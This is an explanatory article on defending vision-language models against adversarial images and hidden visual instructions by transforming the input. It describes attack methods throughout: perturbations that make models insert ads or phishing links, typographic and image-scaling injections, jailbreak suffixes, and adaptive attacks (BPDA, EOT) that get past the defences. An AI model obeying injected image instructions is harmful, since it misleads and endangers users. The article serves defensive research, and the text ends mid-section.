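# Image transformation as a defence against adversarial images and hidden instructions

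## What hidden instructions in images are, and how altered copies can reveal them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and receipts, and operate software from screenshots. Many of the images come from strangers, through web pages, shared documents or email attachments. Security researchers call it visual prompt injection when a third party places an instruction in such an image and the model follows it instead of the user. The user may see nothing odd in the picture. The model may add an advertisement to the end of an otherwise correct answer, give a link to a phishing site, or send an unrequested command to one of its software tools.

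One family of defences alters the image before the model sees it, which is called an input transformation. The defender compresses, blurs, resizes or redraws the image, or replaces it with a description, and then either gives the model the altered copy or checks whether the model's answers to several copies agree. The defender hopes the change will remove the hidden instruction but keep the meaning of the picture.

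### How image content comes to act as an instruction

A language model works on tokens, the short pieces into which software splits a text, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. To let the model take images, developers attach an image encoder, a second neural network that typically cuts the picture into small patches and produces embeddings from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, describe the arrangement with a formula that, in simpler letters, reads

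y = D( T(p) ⊕ V(x) )

Here p is the user's prompt, x is the image, T and V are the text and image encoders, and ⊕ joins their outputs end to end. The language decoder D produces the answer y from this joined sequence. Nothing in the formula marks the text part of the sequence as instructions and the image part as data.

At each text position, the decoder uses attention to take a weighted average of values attached to the other tokens, including the image tokens. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared these values for attacked images and their clean originals, and found that much of the attack's effect was a shift in one direction, common to all the image tokens. Such a shift affects every word of the answer, whichever part of the picture the model attends to. Removing that direction stopped 90% of the successful attacks of one type and 54% of another, while removing a random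 direction stopped 8%. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) instead locates the effect in a very small subset of the image tokens. The two accounts are a little hard to reconcile, though Nguyen and colleagues attribute the attacks that survived to changes that differ from token to token.

VLMs can treat words in a picture as a command. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs a single instruction, either as text or as a picture of text, and the models complied almost every time in both cases. They then gave the models two contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one as text and the other as a picture. The models followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the pictured one, depending on the model.

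They trace this preference to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, because its examples are overwhelmingly text. When they tuned three models on harmless instructions rendered as images, injected image instructions succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The preference is therefore a by-product of current training, and training models to work from screenshots could erode it. It also matters less than tests with conflicting instructions suggest, because many injected instructions, such as a request to add a link at the end of the answer, don't contradict the user's text.

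### Three kinds of hidden content

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to make a model give an output the attacker wants. The attacker picks a target answer and calculates the model's gradients, which measure how the probability of that answer would change with each pixel. The attacker then uses the gradients to adjust the image over many steps, making the target answer more likely. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* this took 2,000 steps and between one and three and a half hours per image. The finished image contains no written text, and the attack does not depend on the model's ability to read. When the perturbation encoded an advertisement for an investment scheme, the advertisement appeared in 33% of the answers from LLaVA, an open-source VLM, compared with 9% when the same request was typed as text.

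The attackers in that test had white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. With black-box access an attacker sees only outputs, and often has to compute the perturbation on some other model and hope that it transfers. Transfer was weakest to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the one commercial model in the test. White-box attacks remain very effective on open models: Nguyen and colleagues used the same method to insert spam or malicious links and recorded attack success rates of 87% to 99% on four undefended VLMs. (The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output.)

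A perturbation that people notice is of little use, so researchers hold the attacker to a perturbation budget. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value runs from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move any value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, i runs over all the pixel values, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call this maximum the l∞ norm of the change. It is one of several measures that Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, list; the l2 norm, for instance, limits the total of the squared changes, so a few pixels may move a long way if the rest stay put. Budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 are also common, and success rates mean little without them. Doubling the budget from 16/255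 to 32/255 raised the share of answers with the attacker's positive slant from 26% to 44% on one model in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*.

Hidden instructions can also be text that a person could read but overlooks, such as small print at the foot of a page or pale letters on a pale wall. Placing readable words in an image to attack a model is called a typographic attack. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, hid such text within a perturbation budget, which limits how much each pixel can change but doesn't prevent the changes from spelling words. His algorithm finds the most evenly coloured areas of a photograph and shifts every pixel inside the letters by the full budget. The photographs showed cats and dogs, and the text was an instruction to name a wrong breed. With a budget of 8/255 and the text repeated eight times, the 72-billion-parameter model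 Llava-Next-72B named the attacker's breed on 37.6% of 500 images. At 32/255, the best result was 76.6%. Gradient-based perturbations that Zhu computed with a smaller related model or the shared image encoder reached at most 7.8% at 8/255.

More capable models were easier to attack this way. All the models in Zhu's preliminary test could read the words in the picture, but only the larger ones acted on them.

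The remaining kind of content appears only after resizing. Software commonly resizes an image before the encoder receives it. Zhu, for example, resized all images to 672 by 672 pixels, from originals that ranged from 137 by 103 to 3264 by 2448. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker arranges the pixels so that words appear in the smaller version, and the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees.

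### Rewording a text, and the nearest thing for images

The reasoning behind altered copies is easiest to see in text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a defence against an attack that adds a computed string of 20 tokens, mostly gibberish, to a harmful request so that the model stops refusing. The string works because of its exact tokens. The defence had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt before the target model received it. A competent paraphrase keeps the request but is unlikely to reproduce the gibberish.

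| Model | Attack success, no defence | With paraphrase | Without the attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, the paraphrase cancelled nearly all the compliance with harmful requests that the string had added. On Alpaca there was almost nothing to cancel, because the model complied with 95% of those requests even without the string (last column), so its result does not show that the defence failed. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality on ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%. Researchers still use it to test new attacks, as *MemPoison* (2026) does for text stored in the memory of AI agents.

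Jain and colleagues took the idea of paraphrasing from computer vision, where earlier defences had used a generative model to encode an image and redraw it. The analogy is weaker for images, because a paraphrase can replace every word of a request without changing what is being asked, while much of a picture's meaning depends on particular pixels. Any edit can therefore remove or distort details needed to answer some questions. Blurring removes small print, a mirror flip reverses lettering and swaps left with right, and a greyscale copy is useless to someone asking about the colour of a wire.

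Nguyen and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then has a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) redraw it. DiffPure stopped every attack in their tests on four VLMs, but the models kept only 67.5% to 89.3% of their normal scores across thirteen benchmarks. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, because the redrawing erased fine text.

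A description in words comes closer to a true paraphrase. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests giving the model a sanitised description, written with the user's question in mind, instead of the raw image. However, the description can omit details, and a VLM that writes it is itself exposed to the attacked image.

### Replacing the image or comparing the answers

A variant is an altered copy of an image that should mean the same to a person as the original. Defenders use variants in two ways. In purification, the defender alters the image to remove a perturbation and gives the model the altered version instead of the original. In detection, the defender runs the model on both the original and its variants and looks for disagreement. JailGuard is a detector that runs a model on eight variants and compares its answers. Detectors of this kind compute a divergence, which measures how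 much the answers differ, and raise an alarm when the divergence passes a threshold.

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* contains a small test of each. For purification, the researchers applied JPEG compression to images carrying a hidden instruction to answer in a positive tone. The share of positive answers from the VLM MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 33%. Clean images drew positive answers 8% of the time, so most of the attack's effect remained. When the hidden instruction asked for a negative tone, the same compression removed the effect completely. The share of negative answers fell from 33% to 7%, below the 16% for clean images.

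The detection test compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of its variants, where a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. On MiniGPT-4, clean images averaged 0.860 and attacked images 0.605, a gap large enough to be usable. On LLaVA the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the ranges overlapped. When the variant was a random change of colour, LLaVA's clean images even differed from their copies more than the attacked ones did. A picture has no exact paraphrase, so harmless images also differ from their variants, and the threshold for flagging an attack has to be set above that normal level of difference.

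Purification degrades the input for every user, even when there is no attack. Detection affects harmless images only when it flags them by mistake, and the share of harmless inputs it flags is the false alarm rate. Detection also requires extra runs of the model. Jain and colleagues thought the most realistic option was to combine the two by paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector had flagged, so that a false alarm would somewhat reduce the quality of the answer but the user would still get one.

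### Four pixels, and an attacker who knows the defence

Take four neighbouring pixels, and suppose that the defence replaces each such block with its average. The attacker has a budget of 8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 102 | 101 | 99 | 100.5 |
| Changes of +8, −8, +8, −8 | 108 | 94 | 109 | 91 | 100.5 |
| Changes of +8, +8, +8, +8 | 108 | 110 | 109 | 107 | 108.5 |

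Both attacks use the whole perturbation budget, but averaging erases the alternating one completely and leaves the uniform one at full strength. An attacker who computes a perturbation against the model alone, without any transformation, has no reason to favour patterns that survive averaging, so part of the perturbation will be fragile enough that a transformation can destroy it.

An attacker who knows about the averaging step, A, can search for a change δ that makes the model give the target answer on A(x + δ) instead of on x + δ. Since A(x + δ) = A(x) + A(δ), only the average change in each block matters. This cuts the number of values the attacker can control independently by three quarters, but many remain. A colour image of 672 by 672 pixels has 1,354,752 values, and averaging in blocks of four leaves 338,688, each of which the attacker can move by the full 8.

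Zhu's faint letters already have this shape, though he wasn't trying to evade a defence, because every pixel in a letter changes by the same amount. He expected that redrawing the image with a diffusion model, or adding random noise, would not fully remove the outlines, but he did not test this. The uniform pattern is also a problem for a detector that looks for divergence between answers. If the instruction survives in every variant, all the answers will match what the attacker wanted, and the divergence will stay low.

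An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the defender first specifies the defence completely, and the attacker then uses that knowledge in any way the threat model allows. Jain and colleagues showed how this could work against a paraphrasing defence. The attacker finds a string that breaks the target model, then a second prompt that makes the paraphraser output that string. With white-box access to the paraphraser, the researchers got it to reproduce all 10 tokens of a test string.

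They still thought such attacks hard to mount in practice, because the text attacks of 2023 needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Images don't present the same difficulty, because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can use gradients to work out how to change them.

This is why a result against attackers unaware of the defence is weak evidence that it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that "defending against non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient." Many tests still include only such attacks, though *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) warns that its defence results do not account for attackers who adapt. Nguyen and colleagues did test adaptive attacks on their own defence, which edits the model's internal values instead of the image. On the VLM Qwen2-VL, attackers unaware of the defence succeeded 0.6% of the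 time on average. Attackers who optimised their images to survive the edit succeeded 25.8% of the time when the image had to work for many questions and 22.9% when it targeted one. Attackers who also tried to stay below the detector's thresholds did worse, because hiding the signs of the injection weakened it.

The defence's own designers built the attacks that produced those figures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had also tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks. The 25.8% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

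## JPEG compression, smoothing and quilting: the 2017 test and how it was defeated

Researchers tried image transformations as a defence for classifiers years before they tried them on VLMs. A classifier is a network that gives a picture one label, such as "tabby cat", and an attacker only has to make it give a wrong one. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations, including JPEG compression, and found that the best stopped most attacks. By February 2018 other researchers had adapted the attack and cut the accuracy of the strongest version of the defence to zero. JPEG compression is still a common baseline in tests on VLMs.

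### The five transformations

Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. This changes the perturbation's position and scale from those the attacker computed it for. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of 8 levels instead of 256, which removes many small changes.

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones because people hardly notice them. Much of a typical perturbation consists of fine detail, so the rounding removes part of it, while words large enough to read mostly survive. Guo and colleagues used quality 75 out of 100, which is fairly mild compression.

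Their remaining two transformations rebuild the picture. Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels, discards the rest, and looks for the smoothest image that still fits the pixels it kept. With a mask M that is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a discarded one, it solves

min over z of ‖ M ⊙ (z − x) ‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the incoming image, z is the reconstruction, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The part with M penalises z for departing from x at the kept pixels. It ignores the discarded ones, so whatever the attacker did to those is lost. TV(z), the total variation, measures how much neighbouring rows and columns differ:

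TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

Here k indexes the colour channels, i the rows and j the columns. The weight λ controls the trade-off between fidelity and smoothness. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.03.

The four pixels from the earlier averaging example (100, 102, 101, 99) have a total variation of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The alternating change of 8 raises it to 14 + 15 + 18 = 47, so the minimisation strongly favours smoothing the change away. The uniform change leaves it at 5 and would add to the penalty only at the edges of the shifted area.

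Image quilting rebuilds the incoming picture from pieces of clean photographs. The defender first collects a million small patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, from those photographs. For each position in the incoming picture, the program pastes in either the most similar patch or one chosen at random from the ten most similar. It hides the seams by cutting the overlapping patches where they differ least. The result contains none of the incoming pixels, but the attacker still has some influence over which patches the program picks.

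### What Guo and colleagues measured

The tests used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier was ResNet-50, which labels about 76% of clean test images correctly, so no defence could be expected to do better.

Guo and colleagues ran four attacks, all of which follow the classifier's gradients. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

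x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ(x, y) )

The loss ℓ measures how badly the classifier does on image x with true label y, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. An iterative version repeats the step ten times. DeepFool estimates the nearest boundary between two labels and moves the image across it. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Any change of label counted as a success.

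They measured the size of a perturbation relative to the image, as ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, averaged over all images. A value of 0.06 means the change is 6% as large as the image. Without a transformation, FGSM succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, and the other attacks succeeded almost every time.

In the gray-box setting, the attacker had the classifier's architecture and weights but did not know that images would be transformed before classification. With an ordinary ResNet-50, cropping and rescaling restored accuracy on attacked images to between 40% and 60%, while total variance minimization and quilting restored it to between 30% and 40%. Accuracy with quilting stayed almost the same as the perturbation grew, but quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

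Part of that damage arose because the classifier had never seen quilted images. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers on transformed images and attacked those. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly at a perturbation size of 0.06. The last column gives results for a rival defence, a larger network trained on adversarial images made against other models.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting | Adversarial training |
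|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 66% | 70% | 80% |
| FGSM | 50% | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| Iterative FGSM | 44% | 41% | 33% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 45% | 45% | 35% | 2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41% | 48% | 31% | 22% |

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did poorly in this setting, and Guo and colleagues called them weak defences. The other three look far better than the adversarially trained model against every attack except FGSM, which that model had been trained on. Guo and colleagues noted that the comparison favoured their defences in one respect, because the attacker did not know about the transformation, and disadvantaged them in another, because adversarial training assumes prior knowledge of the attacks and their defences do not.

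The defences did even better in the black-box tests, where the attacker computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the defender used a different network trained on transformed images. Quilting stopped 80% to 90% of these attacks, even at perturbation sizes close to 0.08. The best combination used cropping, total variance minimization and quilting with a newer network, Inception-v4. It labelled about 71% of attacked images correctly, compared with 75% of clean ones.

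In their summary, Guo and colleagues wrote that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. In both settings, the attacker did not know which transformation the defender would apply. This is odd, because they had faulted other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

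### Why they expected it to hold anyway

Guo and colleagues argued that, when attackers know the defence, the important question is whether they can build the transformation into the attack. They thought median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, would probably be a poor defence because software can compute gradients through the filter as easily as through the classifier. In their view, a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, meaning that it has no usable gradient.

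Total variance minimization and quilting are both random and hard to differentiate. Quilting chooses one patch from a list, so its output changes in jumps and gives an attacker no useful gradient. Total variance minimization solves an optimisation problem over a random set of pixels. Because of the randomness, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on every picture the defence might produce, which is harder than making it work on one. Guo and colleagues considered the randomness particularly important.

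The argument is reasonable, but it addresses only how hard the attacker's calculation is, not whether the transformed classifier still makes mistakes. If small changes that fool the classifier still exist, the defence depends on nobody finding a way to search for them.

### Obfuscated gradients, and a stand-in for the transformation

The weakness is easiest to see in bit-depth reduction. The 8 levels lie about 36 apart, and a pixel value of 98 rounds to 109. If the attacker raises or lowers the pixel by 1, it still rounds to 109. The gradient through the rounding step is therefore zero, and an attack program that relies on the gradient cannot use it to choose which way to change the pixel. But if the attacker lowers the pixel by 7, to 91, it rounds to 73. A change within a budget of 8/255 then becomes a change of 36 in the picture that the classifier receives.

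Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this kind of effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The harmful perturbations still exist, but the defence spoils the gradients that attackers normally use to find them. Rounding and discrete choices produce shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. Random transformations produce stochastic gradients, where the gradient calculated for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. Long loops of computation can produce gradients that shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

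Their method for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the transformation and the classifier to get an output. The backward pass works from the output towards the pixels, combining the sensitivity of each step along the way. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the real transformation in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it.

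For most transformation defences, a very crude replacement is enough. The defender wants the altered image g(x) to look like the original x, so that the classifier can still recognise it. The attacker can therefore pretend that g returns its input unchanged, which gives it a derivative of 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the current version of the attacked image. The attacker transforms the image, computes what change to the transformed image would help fool the classifier, and makes that change to the untransformed image.

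Suppose that, in the rounding example, a darker pixel would push the classifier towards the wrong label. The classifier receives 109, and its gradient points downwards, so the attacker lowers the pixel from 98 to 97. The classifier's input doesn't change, because 97 also rounds to 109, but the gradient still points downwards, so the attacker keeps lowering the pixel. At 91, the rounded value drops to 73. Each step follows only an approximate gradient, and an attack of this kind often needs more steps than usual, but it still works.

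BPDA exploits the resemblance between the transformed image and the original, which is hard for a defender to give up because the transformation is only useful if the resemblance remains. The closer the resemblance, the better the crude replacement works. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in the forward pass too, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether on the defences where they tried it. The attacker therefore has to run the image through the real defence, even if the gradient is only approximate.

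### The result against the five transformations

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original result on another classifier, Inception-v3, where the strongest transformations kept more than 60% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01. They then attacked each transformation with knowledge of how it worked. They used BPDA with the do-nothing replacement against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and averaged the gradient over many random crops to defeat cropping. They combined the two methods against total variance minimization and quilting.

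The attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%. The attackers had also set themselves a harder task than Guo and colleagues had, because they tried to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label for each of 1,000 images. They succeeded every time. The perturbation size was 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the size in their comparison with adversarial training.

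Combining several of the transformations would probably not have saved the defence. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which a combination was usually little stronger than its strongest member. Their one exception, which came from correspondence with the designers, is that quilting may hold up better if the attacker does not know exactly how the defender does it. A defender who kept those details secret would be relying on the sort of secrecy that Kerckhoffs's principle warns against.

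Other defences failed besides the five transformations. In their conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the researchers counted 13 papers on defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of these claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly.

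Defense-GAN, which was only partly defeated, redraws handwritten digits with an image generator. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial images, which changes the classifier itself. Under the new attacks, the better of them still had a modest 47% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

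Some warning signs appear in ordinary test results. A white-box attacker has every option that a black-box attacker has, so if black-box attacks do better, the white-box attack is probably not working properly. The same problem is likely when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or when a larger perturbation budget brings no more success. If the attacker may change the image without limit and still fails on some pictures, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues also argue that making the attacker compute for ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

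### JPEG against images that carry instructions

Zhang and colleagues' perturbations in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* have to steer whole answers instead of flipping a label, which ought to make them more fragile. The version published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 covers three transformations on the VLM MiniGPT-4: JPEG compression, Gaussian noise (a small random change to every pixel) and DiffPure's redrawing. The table gives the share of answers with the tone the attacker wanted. Clean images drew positive answers 18% of the time and negative answers 16%.

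| Transformation | Positive, whole-image perturbation | Negative, whole-image perturbation | Positive, visible patch | Negative, visible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| JPEG | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

JPEG compression worked well against perturbations spread over the whole image. It left the rate for the positive instruction 5 points above the rate for clean images and brought the rate for the negative instruction below its clean-image rate. The 2024 version of the work reported a much worse result for the positive instruction, partly because it gave the clean-image rate as 8% instead of the newer 18%. The newer figure is more plausible because, unlike 8%, it adds up to 100% with the negative and neutral shares for clean images.

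The figures from Zhang and colleagues support only JPEG and DiffPure as defences, although the researchers write that Gaussian noise gave similar results and that all three blocked the attack. With noise, the negative instruction worked as well as with no defence, and the positive one worked better. Either the noise was useless or the table contains an error.

Zhang and colleagues did not re-optimise the whole-image perturbations against any of the three transformations. They argue that an attacker could include the transformation in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues had done, but their own adaptive attack instead confined the perturbation to a visible patch. JPEG compression barely affected it, reducing positive answers from 54% to 52%. An attacker can presumably make much larger changes inside a patch, and large changes survive JPEG's rounding. DiffPure removed most of the patch's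 effect. A user might also notice the patch. Zhang and colleagues call their defence tests preliminary and leave an adaptive attack that people cannot see as an open problem.

So the good JPEG figures come from the same kind of test that Guo and colleagues ran in 2017, in which the attacker had not planned for the compression. Other recent results for VLMs show a similar partial benefit. *PDA* (2026) tested a defence that works mainly on the text side, against attacks with a budget of only 2/255. In those tests, JPEG alone raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult object pictures, and from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. Adding PDA to JPEG raised these figures to 61% and 77%, so many of the errors that remained after compression could be corrected by another defence.

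The attack's success rate after compression also depends on the type of picture. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests JPEG on five VLMs, using perturbations computed on one of them. After compression, the attack still succeeded on 4% to 8% of everyday photographs, depending on the model, and on 12% to 36% of pictures from TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the scene.

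*DRIFT* (2026) did optimise an attack through JPEG. It targeted vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written task and produce robot movements. The attack places a computed patch in the scene to make the robot fail. The paper tested several compression levels on four groups of simulated tasks. At quality 75 or higher, which includes the setting Guo and colleagues used, the patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the groups. The attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the groups only when quality was roughly 50 to 60 or lower. Compression that strong also removes detail the model may need.

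At JPEG quality 50, an attacker who ignored the compression succeeded 2% of the time. When the researchers included JPEG in the optimisation loop, success rose to 28.7%, still far below the 100% of 2018. They conclude that JPEG is a reasonable mitigation that takes little compute, because the adapted attack remained much weaker than an attack on an undefended model. But they ran the test as a first probe of a simple defence, and a more determined attacker might do better. The 28.7% is the better figure for deciding whether to rely on JPEG, since an attacker can find out about the compression as easily as the researchers did.

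## Random transformations and voting over many copies

JPEG compression alters a given picture the same way every time, so an attacker can test attacks against it in advance. Choosing the transformation at random for each image makes this harder. Guo and colleagues used some randomness in their crops and masks, and later researchers used much more. Some also ran the model on many randomly altered copies of an image and took a vote among the outputs, and one form of voting comes with a mathematical guarantee.

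### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 by 299 image to a random size below 331 by 331, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame filled with zeros. An image with sides of s pixels fits into the frame in (332 − s)² positions, so the number of possible results is

Σ (332 − s)², for s from 299 to 330, = 12,528

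Perturbations from iterative attacks tend to depend on exactly how the pixels line up with the classifier's calculations. In one test, enlarging the image by a single pixel restored the Inception-v3 classifier's accuracy to 97.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

For the main tests, Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their classifiers labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Randomisation alone lowered it to between 97.3% and 99.3%. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 under attack. The last column comes from a subset of 500 images.

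| Attack | No defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker plans for 1 pattern | Attacker plans for 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ε = 10) | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The attackers in the last column planned for fewer than 0.2% of the possible patterns, and the Carlini-Wagner attack already made the model misclassify more than a third of the images. Xie and colleagues thought an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be the strongest possible, but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

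They got better results with an adversarially trained classifier behind the random layers, which kept 86.1% accuracy against the same Carlini-Wagner attack. A version of this combination came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker doesn't have to try every pattern, because a sample is enough to estimate the average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a method based on this idea, which they called expectation over transformation (EOT). They were not trying to break a defence. They wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier from any angle, and treated changes of viewpoint and lighting as random transformations. The attacker looks for the image x′ that solves

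max over x′ of E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

where x is the original image, y* is the label the attacker wants, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution T. E is the average over that distribution. The first average rewards images that get the wrong label under most transformations. The second penalises visible differences, measured by the distance d, and λ sets the balance between them.

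The attacker can't compute the averages exactly but can estimate their gradient, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For a loss ℓ and m sampled transformations,

∇ E[ ℓ(t(x′)) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ ℓ(tⱼ(x′))

Suppose the transformation has three equally likely forms. Raising one pixel by a set amount adds 5 to the attacker's score under the first form, subtracts 4 under the second and adds 2 under the third. The average is +1, so the attacker raises the pixel, even though doing so lowers the score a third of the time. The attacker then draws new transformations for the next step.

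An attacker can defeat randomness in principle because the defender has to draw from some fixed distribution. *Stochastic Security* (2020) shows formally that a classifier that averages its output over all the random draws, F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ], is itself deterministic. The attacker can attack F without knowing which transformation the defender will draw next. Randomness can help only if few perturbations within the attacker's budget work under most of the transformations.

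Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 flat images with random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and added noise. On average, the classifier gave an image the attacker's label under 96.4% of the transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

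The method requires more computation, because the attacker must compute m gradients at each step instead of one. The estimate's error falls only in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Researchers typically use 10 to 30 samples per step, according to *Stochastic Security*.

The attacker may also have to distort the image more visibly. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Their simulated 3D objects needed changes about a hundred times as large per pixel as the flat images did. This helps the defender when the size of the perturbation is strictly limited, but it matters less when the attacker can use a visible patch.

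### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make that range as wide as possible. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 transformations and applies up to 10 of them to each image in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the main groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes, greyscale and denoising. The designers confirmed that they could defeat each transformation on its own every time, but hoped that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations.

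NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports the results on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its top five choices.

| Classifier | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
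| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claimed a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, but they got this figure by dividing 36% by the adversarially trained model's 1.5%, which is a very low baseline. BaRT also lowered top-1 accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points. With 10 transformations, the success rate of attacks aimed at one particular wrong label fell to zero.

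These tests included attackers who knew the defence. They used EOT with up to 40 samples, and BPDA for transformations without a usable gradient. All the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers, which BaRT's designers cited as another point in its favour. But we can't infer from that total how long one good attack would take.

### Two re-evaluations in 2022

The attack in BaRT's own evaluation turned out to be weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT with advice from its designers, who could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255.

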